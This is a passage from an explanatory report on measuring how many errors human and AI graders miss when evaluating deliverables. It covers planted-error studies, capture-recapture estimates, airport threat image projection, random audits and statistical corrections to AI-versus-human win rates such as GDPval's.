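Pooling helped because the systems missed different errors. Running the same model three times found nothing new. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Adding more AI checkers may therefore do little to catch omissions like the three tenancies left out of the reply in GDP.xlsx.

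The detection rates depend on how hard the errors were. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones. The rates also depend on an AI judge's decisions about which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions by hand.

Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, shows how much a spreadsheet's difficulty can affect AI error-checking. In a test called FLARE, 20 AI models from early 2025 or before looked for 12 planted errors in a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, GPT-4o found nine and GPT-4o mini found two. Thorne then gave the models formulas that classify triangles, with four planted logic errors. No model found or fixed the two formulas that returned the wrong side of the triangle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one point out of eight. These models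 are now old, but a perfect score on an easy spreadsheet would still be weak evidence that a checker is reliable on a complicated one.

Tools can help an AI checker find errors that are hard to spot by reading. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when given the same instructions and the ability to run code.

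A system that was required to open the cited papers found 47% of the misreported citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models' training seemed to cover the literature already. Even this system missed about half of the citation errors, so a reviewer can't assume that an AI checker with access to the sources has verified the citations.

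Detailed instructions helped some models much more than others. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request with 978 lines of instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate on the astrophysics papers rose from 12% to 37%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed, from 60.5% to 61.3%.

### Does the checker need to be a different model?

An AI model may overlook its own mistakes for the same reason it made them. Song tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

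The improvement may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance.

The two models also tended to miss some of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 96, but they found 85 and both missed the other 65. These results come from Korean-language work and models from early 2026, and an automatic program matched the findings to the errors, so the exact rates may not carry over.

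A different model can also make mistakes of its own. Song classified 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models as caused by the reviewer model's training. Most often, the model claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. Similarly, a checker whose training data ended before 2025 could reject the permanent first-year deduction in the purchase package as an invented rule. The actual error is applying that deduction to the office building.

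### Do people find more errors with an AI checker?

A checker can find many errors without improving the final review, because the reviewer may already have found the same ones or may search less afterwards. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, measured the combined result of checker and reviewer. They asked 29 people with professional programming experience to review small programs containing 48 planted problems in total. For each program, participants started with no review, a review by GPT-4, or a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers also presented as AI-generated.

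| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If participants had kept those and been as good at searching as people without AI, they would have found roughly 70%. Instead, they found few planted problems that GPT-4 had missed. They reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were mostly less serious. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that AI saved time.

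Participants who started from GPT-4's list mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged. Across all the reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for people without AI. Reviewers who all start from the same AI list will tend to miss the same errors, so a team gains less from pooling their findings.

GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026. The complete review shows what a much better checker could do, since reviewers accepted its findings and caught nearly every error. But all of those findings were correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would tell real errors from false alarms. The law students in Worledge's experiment benefited from an imperfect assistant, perhaps because it covered a fixed set of requirements and showed its evidence for each.

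There is less evidence from workplaces. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that human comments fell from an average of 0.31 to 0.28 after developers got an AI reviewer, but the drop was not statistically significant. The drop may mean that people looked less carefully, or that the AI had already made some of their points. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close.

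### How much time do false alarms take?

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in Litvak's test, or about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, checking the comments on one paper would take an hour and 42 minutes. Litvak did not measure how many comments were false alarms, and some probably identified real flaws in the original papers.

Published estimates of precision vary widely. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 that removes false alarms in a second pass. They examined 316 of its findings in published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted errors. In Song's study, only about 30% of the findings from Claude and GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, but Song counted correct comments about other flaws as false alarms. Bianchi's team sampled only papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially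 serious, which may have made its precision look higher than it would be on cleaner work.

Severity labels are only a rough guide to what to check first. In Song's data, the other companies' models labelled 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their false alarms as major or critical.

Despite these drawbacks, AI checkers can check material that people tend to skip. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' suggestions, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, several scientists praised AI reviewers for reading a paper's code and finding discrepancies. One wrote that Gemini 3.0 had uncovered a bias that nobody could have found from the manuscript alone.

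Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This would keep the AI's list from steering their search, though the experiment didn't test this approach. With an hour for the purchase package, a reviewer could spend 40 minutes alone and the last 20 on ten of the AI's findings, starting with those that affect the price and come with a formula or source passage to check. The AI checker should have to examine every formula and figure, whatever the author's record, because Lijo's AI reviewer often looked nothing up when told that errors were rare.

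## How can a grading study measure what its graders missed?

Researchers can estimate what graders missed by planting known errors, comparing the lists of several reviewers, or auditing a random sample of deliverables in full. Planting errors measures how often the graders catch them. Comparing lists takes less work but usually undercounts missed errors. A full audit takes the most work, but it is the only one of these methods that shows directly how many verdicts would change if the missed errors were counted.

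### Planting known errors

A planting study could work like this:

1. Pick some AI deliverables and some human ones at random, and copy them.
2. Put one error into each copy and carry its effects through every file, so that a wrong total in the workbook also appears in the report and the deck.
3. Have two experts confirm that the change is wrong and that a grader could prove it from the files or a public source.
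4. Mix the altered copies into the ordinary comparisons, and give the unaltered versions to other graders.
5. Once a grader has given a verdict, ask which errors they noticed.

A grading study needs more than verdicts, because a verdict doesn't show whether the grader saw the error. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers made seven copies of a project, put a different error into each and had seven AI models mark them. Only fabricated data changed the average mark much. A copy with a wrong headline finding scored about as well as the original, but the marks don't show whether the models missed the error or thought it minor.

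Asking for a list may also make graders look harder in later comparisons. Researchers could check for this by asking only half the graders for lists and comparing the two groups' win rates.

If graders find nine of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. The interval narrows slowly as the number of plants grows:

| Planted errors | Found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
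|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 26% to 66% |
| 60 | 27 | 33% to 58% |
| 100 | 45 | 36% to 55% |
| 200 | 90 | 38% to 52% |
| 400 | 180 | 40% to 50% |

About 100 planted errors would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 45% from one of 30% or 60%. GDPval's original design had nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in all, so planting an error in one in ten comparisons would provide 198. If one grader sees several planted errors, confidence intervals that treat each error as independent will be too narrow, because a careful grader tends to find most of them and a hurried one few.

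The overall detection rate also depends on which errors researchers plant. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. Suppose graders find 60% of wrong totals, 40% of invented figures and 20% of misapplied rules. If researchers plant equal numbers of each, graders will find 40% of the planted errors. But if half of the real errors are misapplied rules, 30% are invented figures and 20% are wrong totals, the same graders would find only 34%.

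Zubeldia and colleagues planted 12 errors per paper, covering four types at three levels of severity. They spread the errors over three copies of the paper so that no copy had an unusual number of mistakes, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms.

### Are the planted errors realistic?

Planted errors can be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of computer-chip designs. The models reviewed the same designs with two kinds of error, and missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by AI but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single element of correct code. This may be because the real bugs were in code that an AI had generated to look right. In spreadsheets, people found natural and planted errors about equally often, but the natural errors were made by students, not AI.

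Some planted errors turn out not to be real errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers checked 40 errors that an AI model had written into scientific papers and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If graders found 45 of 100 planted errors and a similar share of those 100 were doubtful, they could have found as many as 55% of the valid ones.

Panko's advice to use errors that people made by accident suggests a better source of test errors. Researchers could audit some AI and human deliverables, record the errors they find, and show the unaltered deliverables to new graders. This would also test graders on the natural mix of errors in each type of deliverable, though it would leave out any that the auditors missed.

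### False threats on airport screens

Airports plant targets on a far larger scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the software had added it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

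However, the projection scores overestimated real detection. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who finds 90% of projected threats would find 90% of real ones.

Odd-looking pictures seem to explain only a little of this gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that threats were easier to spot when they lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, as they did in almost one image in six. They estimated that fixing those images would raise the share of missed threats at the airport from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners may also have learned to recognise pictures they had seen before, so a grading study should not reuse the same planted error with the same people.

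Projection can also rank individual screeners, but only with a lot of data. It took about 100 projected threats per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, when most scores were close to the maximum, it took 189. If each comparison contained one planted error and took 109 minutes, a grader would need about 180 hours to get through 100 planted errors. A grading study can therefore measure a group's average detection rate, but it can't measure any one grader's rate well.

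The screeners knew about the projections. That suits airports, which use projection partly to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. In a grading study it's a drawback, because graders who expect planted errors may look harder than usual, and the measured rate would then overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary grading.

Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by warning their experts only that the AI could be wrong. Graders could likewise consent to seeing some altered material without learning how much or when, and get a full explanation afterwards. They shouldn't get feedback after each comparison, since feedback can make people miss rare targets more often.

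### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Researchers brought this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection in 1992, according to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Each reviewer's list of errors counts as a separate catch.

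Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer found half of all the errors, the ten on the second list are half of the total, so the total is 20. The two lists contain 16 different errors, which leaves four that both reviewers missed. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*

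where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared errors. The same lists give a detection rate of 60% for the first reviewer and 50% for the second.

With lists this short, chance can strongly affect the estimate. Chapman's version of the formula, designed for small samples, gives an estimated total of 19.4 errors, with a 95% interval from the 16 known errors to about 25.

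The method assumes that the reviewers worked separately, that each error was equally easy to find, and that everything on the lists is a real error. If each reviewer had one false alarm that the other didn't share, removing them would leave lists of 11 and 9 errors and lower the estimate from 20 to 16.5. Someone therefore has to confirm the errors before doing the calculation.

Errors that are easy for everyone make the estimate too low. Suppose a package has ten easy errors, which each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors and 8.3 of these are found by both, so the formula estimates a total of about 14.6. Together the reviewers have found 13.7, so they appear to have missed about one error when they have actually missed about 16. An error that neither reviewer could recognise, such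 as the tax deduction in the purchase package, has no effect on the estimate.

The estimate will instead be much too high if one reviewer checks only the workbook and the other checks only the sources, because they will find few of the same errors even if they miss very little.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the capture-recapture method on inspections of software requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas met the study's standard, which required a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme estimates. With three inspectors, the best formula's estimates were typically 27% too low. The paper recommends using at least four inspectors and a formula that allows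 some defects to be harder to find than others.

A rough estimate can still help someone decide whether to check a document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated this decision and found that basing it on Chapman's formula worked better than the common practice of never checking again.

GDPval had three graders for each deliverable, so it could have used this method if the graders had listed the errors they found. With only three graders, the result would probably be a minimum.

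### Auditing a random sample

In a full audit, an expert redoes the calculations, opens every source and looks up every rule, with no time limit. The expert checks both deliverables without knowing which is the AI's or which one won. The sample has to include AI wins, ties and losses, so that corrections can be for or against the AI.

The original graders then see the confirmed errors in both deliverables and judge again. New graders would be less attached to the first verdict, but some would disagree with it even without seeing the errors. In Patwardhan and colleagues' second review, experts reversed 23% of GPT-5's losses without any list of errors. If researchers use new graders, some of them should judge the same pairs without seeing the audit's findings, so that this ordinary disagreement can be measured and subtracted.

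Suppose an AI system has a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and researchers audit 100 random comparisons. If the audit changes ten wins or ties to losses and one loss to a win or tie, the corrected rate is nine points lower, at about 76%. Counting only the uncertainty in the correction, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is roughly 70% to 82%.

Auditing a deliverable may take about as long as doing the task. The average GDPval task takes 404 minutes and costs $361 at median wages. At that rate, auditing both deliverables in 100 comparisons would take about 1,350 hours and cost about $72,000, or more if senior experts did the audits. By comparison, grading one model's 1,980 comparisons at 109 minutes each would take about 3,600 hours.

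The human deliverables need auditing only once, because researchers could reuse the results for every later model. Auditing all 220 in the public set would take about 1,480 hours and cost around $79,000.

Auditors miss errors too, so planting a few known errors in the audited files would show how thorough the auditors were. Lijo points out that if an audit misses the same share of flawed deliverables in both groups being compared, it makes the difference between their error rates look smaller but can't create a difference where none exists.

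### Correcting a win rate

When researchers can't audit enough comparisons, they can correct the win rate using the share of planted errors that graders caught. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains the standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Let *a* be the true share of deliverables with a decisive error, *d* the chance that a grader finds one that is there, and *f* the chance that a grader wrongly sees one in a sound deliverable. The share in which graders report a decisive error is

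*p* = *ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*

and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*p* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

In the earlier example with a recorded win rate of 52.4%, graders found decisive errors in 20% of the AI deliverables and 10% of the human ones. If graders catch 45% of planted errors and raise no false alarms, the true error rates are 20/45, or 44%, for the AI deliverables and 10/45, or 22%, for the human ones. Using these rates in the win-rate formula, and assuming every error is found, gives a corrected win rate of 44.2%.

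If the 45% detection rate came from only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 66%, and the corrected win rate from 35% to 49%. With 200 planted errors, the win rate's range narrows to 42% to 46%. Both win-rate ranges assume that graders find AI and human errors equally often, which may be false. If researchers instead planted 100 errors in the AI work and 100 in the human work and measured the two detection rates separately, the range would widen to about 38% to 50% but would no longer depend on that assumption.

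These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the detection rate. To include the remaining uncertainty, researchers can draw a new random sample of tasks from their data, draw a plausible detection rate and recalculate the result, repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval. Kim and colleagues did this 10,000 times when they corrected an AI judge's decisions about whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms.

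The correction becomes unreliable when graders find only a small share of the errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the uncertainty grows in proportion to 1/(*d* − *f*), so at a detection rate of 45% the correction more than doubles any error in the measured share *p*. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a correction that failed for lack of data. With 48 test cases per group, the corrected difference between two groups could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

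A detection rate also applies only to similar graders, files and errors. A rate measured on one-page spreadsheets would probably be too high for packages like the investor's, so the correction for missed errors would be too small.

### What should a study report?

Readers could judge a win rate much better if the study also reported the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Minutes spent on each deliverable and on the reference files | An average per comparison can hide a deliverable that got five minutes |
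| Files, sheets and links that graders opened | Some errors escape because nobody looked, others because someone looked and accepted them |
| Errors found, by type and by side | Graders may find wrong totals but miss misapplied rules |
| Errors planted and found, with an interval | This gives the detection rate |
| Wins, ties and losses before and after an audit | This shows how many verdicts depended on missed errors |

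Most of this would be easy to collect. OpenAI already used monitoring software to time GDPval's graders, and similar software could record which files they opened.

No published comparison of AI and human deliverables seems to report all of this, or even a detection rate for its expert graders. OpenAI's second review covered only losses, and the Remote Labor Index audit covered only successes, so neither used a random sample. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

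Some newer studies have replaced GDPval's human graders with AI judges and check these judges mainly for agreement. In *Joules-to-GDP*, the AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, but this doesn't show whether the judge or the experts found the errors. *WorkFactory* (2026) calculates confidence intervals for its scores by resampling tasks, so the intervals don't account for errors that the judge misses on every task.
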